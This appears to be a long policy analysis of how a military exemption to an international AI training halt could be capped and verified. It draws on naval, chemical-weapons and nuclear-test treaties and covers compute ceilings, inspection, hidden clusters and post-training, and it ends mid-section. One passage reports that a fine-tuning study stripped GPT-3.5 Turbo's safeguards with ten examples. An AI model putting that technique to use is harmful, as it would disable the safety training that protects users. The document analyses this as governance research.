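The Washington treaty limited both individual ships and whole fleets. A capital ship, meaning a battleship or battlecruiser, could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 16 inches. For cruisers, the treaty limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The London Naval Treaty added limits on cruiser totals eight years later, in 1930.

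| Total tonnage allowed | Capital ships, 1922 | Aircraft carriers, 1922 | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, 1930 | Other cruisers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 | 100,450 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | none agreed | none agreed |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | none agreed | none agreed |

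Between 1922 and 1930, there was a cap on the size of each cruiser but not on the total. All five navies built cruisers at or near the individual limit, which became the standard size for a new heavy cruiser. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals. The London treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, the British 15 and Japan 12, and the British and Japanese figures matched ships already built or begun. The treaty also let a party exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened it.

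A ceiling that counted only pre-training compute would encourage militaries to shift their effort to post-training, so the ceiling should count both. OpenAI made a similar shift for commercial reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

The Washington treaty's allowance for defensive refits caused a different problem. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to each existing capital ship or carrier for protection against aircraft and submarines. For the 18 capital ships that the United States initially kept, that came to 54,000 tons, a tenth of its ceiling. The US Navy then applied the allowance to two new carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. It counted each ship at 33,000 tons, the limit for such conversions, and left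 out the extra 3,000 tons.

Governments would probably ask for a similar allowance for defensive AI work, such as protecting networks or making models safer, and it could be far larger than a tenth. PC Gamer reported that a large part of the compute for GPT-6 Astra apparently went into safety and alignment. If safety training didn't count towards the ceiling, a military could classify much of an ordinary training run as safety work. A safer clause would count defensive work towards the ceiling and set the ceiling high enough to include it.

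Some navies also understated their ships' tonnage. Japan's *Myōkō*-class cruisers, officially 10,000 tons, displaced nearly 11,000, and Italy's *Zara* class exceeded 11,000. These overruns of about 10 per cent gave the ships a modest advantage. A compute overrun of that size would hardly matter, since changing the number format alone could make a 2.5-fold difference.

Japan found larger advantages in the treaties' definitions. The Washington treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000. The London treaty then extended the limits to smaller carriers. A compute ceiling would have the same loophole if small runs didn't count towards the yearly total. Japan also built its *Mogami*-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns to fit the less restricted category, then swapped the guns for 8-inch ones after the limits had lapsed. The equivalent for AI would be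 a data centre with power and cooling for 10,000 chips but only 800 installed.

The ceilings on capital ships held fairly well while the treaty lasted. The parties scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Naval technology moved slowly, so the limits could stay fixed for a long time. Article XXI provided for a conference on technical developments eight years after the treaty took effect. If training compute became three times as productive each year, the same amount would be more than 6,000 times as productive after eight years.

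### The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for a defence exemption because it bans a military technology but allows small amounts for protection. Armies need some nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes.

Under Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, a country may hold no more than one tonne of the most toxic agents, such as sarin and VX, at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year. These limits cover research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective uses combined. The main production must take place at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.

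This is much like capping a military's chips and its yearly operations at one listed site. The limit on reaction vessels works like a chip cap, because it prevents a country from building a plant that could produce an arsenal in a few weeks.

The permitted one tonne is too little for any country to fight a long chemical war, because battlefield attacks use up agent quickly. By comparison, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after the convention took effect.

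But the cap offers no protection against attacks that need only a small amount. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. A government planning an assassination would need far less. Against these uses, the convention has to rely on its ban on hostile purposes and on the rule that even permitted amounts be "strictly limited to those which can be justified".

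A compute ceiling prevents a dangerous model only if training one takes more compute than the ceiling allows. That amount is unknown and, unlike the lethal dose of sarin, falls as methods improve. A military also uses up sarin when it attacks, but it can copy a trained model as often as it likes, so one successful run may be enough. A ceiling works best against models that need enormous runs. For dangerous models that need less compute, drafters would have to require a stated purpose for each exempt run, even when the military is well under its limit.

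The convention's history also shows how slowly a treaty can adapt. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The parties agreed to add Novichok agents to the list of the most toxic chemicals in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. In that time, a threefold yearly improvement would multiply what a fixed compute ceiling allows by about twelve.

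### A ceiling for military AI alone

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose research into compute limits that would apply to military AI but not to civilian development, the reverse of the usual defence exemption. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but they write in their own names.

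Limits on general-purpose models are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness, or concentrate power. Fujimoto and Benz think a limit confined to military systems might avoid much of that opposition. They also suspect that compute is a better indicator of specific dangers in military uses than in AI generally.

Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to run experiments measuring how extra compute affects a system's abilities in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant safeguards and a system for monitoring compute in military AI projects across the participating countries. Fujimoto and Benz would base a treaty limit on compute only if the experiments found a robust relationship between compute and these abilities. They propose no ceiling and report no results.

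The evidence they cite for the dangers of military AI fits the proposal poorly. In one study, researchers gave five off-the-shelf language models the role of military or foreign-policy decision-makers, and all five escalated the simulated conflicts. A later study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic behaviour. Developers had trained these models for general use, and a military could adopt any of them without doing any training. A ceiling on military training would therefore not reduce the risk that the studies describe.

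A military-only limit also depends heavily on which systems count as military. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that a country's military institutions develop, operate or use. Under that definition, a commercial model becomes military as soon as an army adopts it, and the limit would apply retroactively to a training run that finished long before. A narrower definition, covering only what the armed forces train themselves, would let companies train the same models and sell them to the military. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with biological research, where decades of negotiation have produced no formal verification system.

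The experiments would still be useful for drafting a ceiling under a general halt. A figure such as 10^25 FLOP is currently based on comparison with past models, without direct evidence of what a military could do with a model trained at that scale. If tests found that target recognition or supply planning improves little beyond 10^24 FLOP, a defence ministry would lose little by accepting a low ceiling. The ministry would resist the ceiling if strategic planning kept improving with scale, and its rivals would then have more reason to insist on it.

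## Checking that the ceiling is kept

Suppose an agreement allows a military 800 chips and 10^25 FLOP a year. Inspectors would have to confirm that the 800 chips did what the military reported, and that the military has no other large cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, bases its whole account of verification on the distinction between these two checks.

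For declared compute, inspectors check that the report is accurate and that the work it describes is allowed. For undeclared compute, they check that known clusters did no extra work and that no hidden clusters exist. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check will detect it.

A state could also split its cheating between declared chips and a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check to allow for this. In the example, inspectors would then have to be able to detect 5 × 10^24 FLOP of unreported work on the declared chips and a hidden cluster of about 400 chips.

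### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four checks on its own, so an agreement that used several would have backups.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Early versions exist, probably hackable | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
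| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and a trusted cluster reruns parts of the declared work | Needs research | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
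| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through protected channels | Usable now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Usable now | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

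The chip features are the most informative. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software, so it could force the chip to keep logs. Confidential Computing lets inspectors run an agreed test on a secret model, and only the result, such as a pass or fail, leaves the chip. The UK AI Security Institute has tried existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. But the participants were willing, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

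The remaining three layers rely on people, and two of them work worst in a military. Engineers at a defence laboratory hold security clearances and risk prison for talking to foreigners. A small programme is also easier to staff with loyal people because it needs few of them. Intelligence agencies would therefore do much of the early checking, as they did in nuclear arms control.

The military programme's small size is a further problem. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for thousands of chips running for several months, and warn that sampling-based methods may not distinguish small violations from noise. A cluster of 800 chips is below that scale, although in a full year it can do as much work as 3,200 chips do in three months.

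### Designs from 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, develops the network tap further. It proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic and process it for later checking in a way both sides can trust. The design is schematic. The device would provide evidence of what declared chips did, but it would not find undeclared chips.

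Another proposal, FlexHEG, puts an extra processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, the processor could count the operations in a training run without counting any twice, and could prove that a cluster did not perform certain work. A yearly ceiling on operations requires both capabilities. The survey also covers a stricter idea, in which a large run can't start until every party has approved it with a cryptographic key. No prototype of that system exists, and its designers still have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when one party doesn't answer.

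The survey by Koopmanschap and Barten considers only whether such mechanisms are technically feasible. It leaves out legal and sovereignty objections, which would be the main obstacle at a military site.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a competent state, with less secure versions possible within months. Fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two years. A military exemption that started before the features were in place would need on-site inspectors.

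### How small a cluster a state could hide

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its buildings and electricity use. Scher and colleagues judge that clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate those of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. These judgements are informal and not based on tests.

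The table shows their judgements alongside the training a hidden cluster of each size could do, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Hidden chips | Chance of finding them, by Scher and colleagues' judgement | Extra training per year (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10^25 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 1.25 × 10^27 | 125 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 1.25 × 10^26 | 12.5 |
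| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 1.25 × 10^24 | 0.125 |

A military that declares 800 chips could double its training by hiding another 800, and the other parties might not notice. Lowering the ceiling to 400 chips wouldn't help much, since the military could hide the 400 it was supposed to give up. The ceiling does prevent a much larger breach, such as repeating the training of GPT-6 Astra within a year. With today's methods, that would take about 80,000 chips, which is close to the size that Scher and colleagues consider impossible to miss.

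Lowering the ceiling below about 1,000 chips therefore achieves little without better ways of finding hidden clusters. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips partly because a cluster that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

To find chips in private hands, governments can require owners to report them, search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and send the police. None of these methods works when the government itself is hiding the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could undermine its own search, and they rely on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

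Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their Executive Council approves challenge inspections, so the United States or China could apparently veto a visit to its own base. Under the Convention's better rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

An exemption also makes a secret programme somewhat easier to hide. A military with a legitimate cluster already employs the engineers, buys the equipment and has a reason to keep outsiders away. If inspectors find suspicious code or purchases, the military can say they belong to the declared site. The records of chip production and transfers in the MIRI draft limit this risk for new chips, but not for chips that went missing before the agreement began.

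### Gentler inspection at military sites

Article VII of the MIRI draft lists the checks that inspectors could apply to a declared cluster:

- inspectors on the site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms in the chips, including remote switches
- declarations of the work done
- reruns of that work

The draft allows lighter, more automated inspection of sensitive sites under paragraph 5, which lets the Technical Body vary the mix of inspection methods based on how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security.

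For a military data centre that does no AI work, both criteria favour light checks. They conflict for an exempt training cluster, which is highly sensitive but certain to be used for AI. Paragraph 5 doesn't specify which criterion takes priority.

Automated checks are also the least mature. Scher and colleagues think current monitoring technology probably has security flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass it. Until it improves, they expect inspectors either to stay on site or to make sure the chips are off. Replacing inspectors with automatic monitoring at a military site would therefore weaken verification where the owner has the most reason and skill to defeat it.

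Drafters can reduce the conflict by choosing limits that inspectors can check less intrusively. Inspectors can enforce a cap of 800 chips by counting the chips once and then watching what enters and leaves the building, without seeing any code. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a similar method at former missile factories for up to thirteen years. They could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but they couldn't enter the factories.

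Spare chips are also easy to check when they are switched off. A military that owns 10,000 chips but is allowed to use only 800 could keep the other 9,200 in a separate, sealed hall without power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras.

A limit on operations requires much more access, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. The MIRI draft would let them restrict the connections between chips to tell training from inference, since training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than inference does. That would suit a military cluster reserved for inference, but not one that is allowed to train models.

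The unfairness that worries Scher and colleagues would be obvious to a company whose data centre hosts foreign inspectors all year while the army's does not, and to a country with no exempt site. The least objectionable version would apply the same rules to every exempt site, whichever country owns it, and require a lower compute ceiling in exchange for lighter inspection.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

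The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a useful precedent because it set a numerical ceiling on secret military work that the other side could measure only approximately. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Verification did not determine the number, since seismic stations could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons. The US arms control agency recommended 75 and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. The limit took effect only in 1976, and until then both countries were free to test larger warheads. Some American prototypes had yields two to seven times the limit.

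To estimate a yield, seismologists measured the size of the shock waves that reached stations outside the testing country. They then applied a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction.

American seismologists had worked out a and b mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves strongly, so a Soviet bomb looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The size of the effect was publicly known. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula overestimated its yield as 300 kilotons.

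US monitors nevertheless began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons once the limit took effect. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 a panel of scientists advising the monitors agreed that the formula needed a site correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested because they wanted to be sure they didn't underestimate Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

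Those accusations were probably wrong. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed them to a failure to allow properly for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical matters, reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the estimates for both countries fell within the range expected if neither had exceeded it.

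### Tolerated breaches and on-site measurement

Weapons designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so in the 1970s the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Either side could still ask for consultations about such a breach, according to the full text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The understanding did not define how large a slight breach could be. It also covered only errors in predicting a bomb's yield, so it did not settle arguments about errors in measuring it.

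Frustrated with seismic estimates, the Reagan administration demanded on-site measurement with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened gave the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic methods. A factor of 1.3 means that, 95 times out of 100, the true yield would lie between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3.

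The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic methods could measure yields about as accurately as CORRTEX if the two countries first calibrated their test sites with explosions of known yield. CORRTEX could also be wrong. When Soviet scientists came to Nevada in 1988 to watch it measure an American test, it gave 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. Soviet seismic stations gave 140, and the US government said the test had been under the 150-kiloton limit.

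A new protocol in June 1990 allowed both methods. Each side could take on-site and nearby seismic measurements of any test planned above 50 kilotons, and inspect the site of any test planned above 35. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after the two sides signed it.

The low inspection triggers made serious cheating much harder. To avoid inspection, a state testing a 300-kiloton bomb had to make the explosion look like 35 kilotons, rather than 150 as before. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) that a large violation would require a long, costly and risky effort. Slight violations could still go undetected, and the committee couldn't rule out that a few had occurred. It accepted this because it saw little military reason for such violations.

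A compute agreement could use the same approach. If the yearly ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, the agreement could require on-site inspectors for any run planned to use more than a quarter of that. To avoid inspection, a military would then have to disguise a large run as one below that threshold.

### How much margin a compute ceiling needs

Inspectors who use power meters and logs would estimate a military's yearly compute with some error, as seismologists did when they estimated the yields of nuclear tests. Suppose the error is a factor of F, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates fall between the true figure divided by F and the true figure multiplied by F.

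Let L be the legal ceiling. If a military uses exactly L, the reading will be above L × F one time in 40, because 5 per cent of readings are off by more than a factor of F and half of those are too high. If the parties want false accusations to be that rare, they should treat only readings above L × F as a breach.

That leaves room to cheat. A military using L × F would get a reading below the alarm level half the time. For inspectors to catch a breach 39 times out of 40, true use would have to reach L × F × F. If D is the amount of compute that the parties are determined to prevent, the legal ceiling should therefore be

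L = D ÷ F².

If D is 10^25 FLOP a year and F is an assumed 1.5, the legal ceiling would be 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP a year, or the yearly output of about 356 chips, and the alarm would sound at 6.7 × 10^24. Allowing for measurement error would therefore cut the compute the parties could otherwise have permitted by more than half. The table gives the figures for other values of F.

| Error factor F | Legal ceiling (FLOP per year) | Alarm level | Use caught 39 times in 40 |
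|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 1.3 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

This margin is cautious. A state can't control the direction of random errors, so one that stays just at the alarm level has only a one in eight chance of going unnoticed for three years, if each year's error is independent. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about nuclear tests. With an error factor of 2, a 300-kiloton test had a 1 in 40 chance of looking legal, and three such tests had a 1 in 64,000 chance.

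Random error also shrinks with more measurements. If inspectors make n independent estimates, each accurate to a factor of F, the combined estimate is accurate to a factor of F^(1/√n). Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 are together accurate to a factor of 1.5. Twelve monthly estimates, each accurate to a factor of 1.5, would give a yearly total accurate to a factor of about 1.12, and the required margin would fall from 2.25 to 1.26.

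Systematic error is much more dangerous, because it repeats every time and a state can learn to exploit it. A wrong assumption about utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, would bias a compute estimate in the way that wrong assumptions about the rock under Kazakhstan biased estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. If inspectors assume 40 per cent and the military's engineers achieve 50, the military does a quarter more training than estimated every month, and repeating the estimate with the same assumption won't reveal it. Mistaking 8-bit arithmetic for 16-bit would cause an even larger error. The MIRI draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, but inspectors still have to know which format the chips used.

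For calibration, the military could run a training job of known size on the listed cluster before exempt work starts, while inspectors record the time and power it takes. They would repeat this whenever the military changed its chips or software. The job could use public code and data, so it would reveal nothing about military models, although it would show how efficiently the cluster runs. An engineer could make the chips perform badly during the test, so inspectors should compare the result with the same job on similar chips elsewhere.

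A chip cap limits how much computation the military can do, even if the estimate is badly wrong. Running nonstop at full speed, 800 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations a year in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10^25 in 8-bit. An inspector who can only count chips still knows that the military can't have exceeded those totals.

### What to do about a slight breach

A training run is much more predictable than a bomb because its developer can count operations as they happen and stop at a chosen number. A compute agreement therefore has little need to allow for accidental overruns. Even a slight breach could do harm. Some cruisers built between the wars exceeded their tonnage limits by about 10 per cent. The same overrun on a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would be 10^24 FLOP, which is as much as the MIRI draft allows for the largest civilian run. A reasonable clause would deduct any overrun from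 the next year's allowance and treat a second one as a violation.

The agreement needs to allow for measurement errors. If ten militaries each train right up to the ceiling and each faces a 1 in 40 chance of a false alarm every year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22 per cent a year. The agreement should therefore set out what happens after a high reading. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks on the point in doubt, a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and partial penalties.

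Governments can also exploit measurement error. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated this error to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests, and that the agencies judging whether the treaty was verifiable opposed further limits. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a ban, but the record gives the argument some support. In 1974 the US government considered an uncertainty of a factor of 2 good enough to verify the treaty. By the late 1980s it demanded a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX.

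A military that dislikes a compute ceiling could do the same, either by accusing a rival on weak evidence or by declaring the ceiling impossible to verify. The MIRI draft makes this possible because the United States and China would each verify compliance independently as well as through the Technical Body. The parties could make it harder by fixing the estimation method, the error factor and the alarm level before the first reading, and changing them only after a new calibration.

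## Allowing only deployment and fine-tuning

A compute ceiling still lets a military train new models. An alternative is to forbid all pre-training but let the military run and adapt existing models. Armed forces would keep the AI tools they had when the halt began and could fine-tune them on their own reports, maps and radio traffic, but nobody would build a stronger base model. Military AI could still improve, but only as much as post-training and inference can add to an old model.

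A few years ago, an exemption for only deployment and fine-tuning would have allowed fairly little progress. Toby Ord writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up pre-training a millionfold. Developers have since turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning after pre-training. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of an existing model, so a loosely worded exemption for "fine-tuning" would permit it at any scale.

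### How armed forces adapt commercial models

The US military already works mostly with models that companies have trained. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to competitors' models. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A military can evidently replace one existing model with another in months, without training a new one.

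Governments could also get much more out of existing models through deployment alone. One US official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. A halt on training would still allow better software around existing models, which would close much of that gap.

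Until this year, models on classified networks could process secret documents in prompts but could not be trained on them, according to The Decoder. Putting a document in a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. The Pentagon now plans to let companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, after a trial with unclassified data. The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Aalok Mehta, a former policy official at OpenAI and Google, warned that a model shared across the department could reveal secrets to personnel without the right clearance.

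That risk gives some users a reason to avoid fine-tuning. Fortune (2026) described a group of smaller companies that help defence users apply off-the-shelf models to confidential data without exposing it through training. Militaries might therefore lose less under an exemption that covers only deployment than they would claim in negotiations.

The Pentagon's contracts cover more than adapting models to secret documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements from July 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. They provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies may also receive military test datasets and briefings to guide their development. Under a halt, "refinement" could cover anything from a week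 of fine-tuning to a year of reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning can also change which requests a model refuses. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a contract document obtained by The Intercept called for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said the wording came from a draft and was not in the final contract. A compute limit could not prevent such a change, because it can take very little compute. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

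Most adaptation to military documents needs little compute. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, the word fragment in which a model reads and writes. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so 10^22 FLOP would train it on

10^22 ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) = 4.5 × 10^10 tokens.

That is about 34 billion words, or roughly seven times the English Wikipedia. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body's staff could examine the training data for any larger run. No military would accept this for classified data, so in practice 10^22 FLOP would be the limit for training on secret material unless the draft included a separate procedure.

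### How much post-training adds

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, the company described applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and science, a program checked the answers, and training reinforced whatever led to correct ones. The experimental version, R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6 per cent of problems at the first attempt on a 2024 US mathematics competition to solving 77.9 per cent.

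DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours for R1 and R1-Zero together, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used for V3. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed, which would put the work at between 2.6 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The rounded totals that Scher and colleagues give for the two models imply up to 10^24 FLOP, but the chips could not have performed that many 16-bit operations in 147,000 chip-hours even at full speed.

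Some gains take far less compute. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep a cluster of that size unmonitored. The model's score on the same competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and to 57 per cent when the researchers made it reason for longer. A stronger Google model had written the worked examples, so the gains came partly from Google's earlier training of that model.

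Companies now sometimes use as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about equal compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the whole model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put reinforcement learning at about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyse the chip industry, wrote in January that major capability gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning.

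Cursor, which makes programming software, is an even clearer case because it specialises in adapting other developers' models. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), it spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. For Composer 2, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. Pre-training Kimi K2, K2.5's predecessor, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cursor's three-quarters was at least 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A military with an open-weight model and enough chips could train it just as heavily for cyber operations.

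The table compares these cases with 10^23 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for a post-training run.

| Further training | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10^19 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 2.6 × 10^22 to 10^23 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Composer 2 | At least 9 × 10^24 | At least 90 |
| Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2,500 |

The limit would have stopped Cursor and xAI but probably not DeepSeek. A military would be unlikely to repeat R1's jump, though, because DeepSeek started from a model with little training in reasoning and most strong models now have a lot. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how performance grows with this kind of training. Performance rose steeply at first, then reached a plateau whose height depended on the method. The same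 10^23 FLOP would improve a model near that plateau much less, though a military could still train it for tasks that nobody had yet trained it on.

### Does post-training create new abilities?

Supporters of the exemption can argue that the base model limits what post-training can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach occasionally.

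Longer training may give a model abilities that its base model lacks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for about 16,000 chip-hours on a wider mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had. At the chip speeds Epoch AI assumes, the training took no more than about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI also argues that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, though it calls the public data on such scaling thin.

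The distinction matters less for a halt than it does in the research. Raising a model's success rate at breaking into a protected network from one in 200 attempts to one in two would turn it from a nuisance to its operators into a weapon. An exemption that allowed only improvements in reliability could therefore still let through much of the progress that the parties wanted to stop.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the result. A program can check whether an attack on a test network succeeded or whether a new training method lowered a model's error rate, but it can't easily check whether an intelligence assessment was wise. Fine-tuning under the exemption would therefore improve models most at hacking, simulated combat and AI research, which are among the abilities a halt is most likely to target.

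### The limit of 10^23 FLOP

The MIRI draft caps post-training and defines it partly by date. Post-training means any training that follows a model's pre-training, as well as any training of an AI created before the agreement. The date rule avoids disputes over whether a method used on an older model is pre-training or post-training. For example, if a developer trains such a model on trillions of new tokens with the same method its creator used, which engineers call continued pre-training, the draft still counts it as post-training.

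Scher and colleagues chose a separate limit for modifying existing models because dozens of them had already passed 10^24 FLOP. The weights of many of these models are public, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can stop large modifications. The limit is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what the draft allows for a new model.

The weakness is that the limit applies to each run, so a military could keep starting new runs from the saved weights. The table shows how quickly the compute adds up, assuming 40 per cent of peak speed, as in the earlier calculations.

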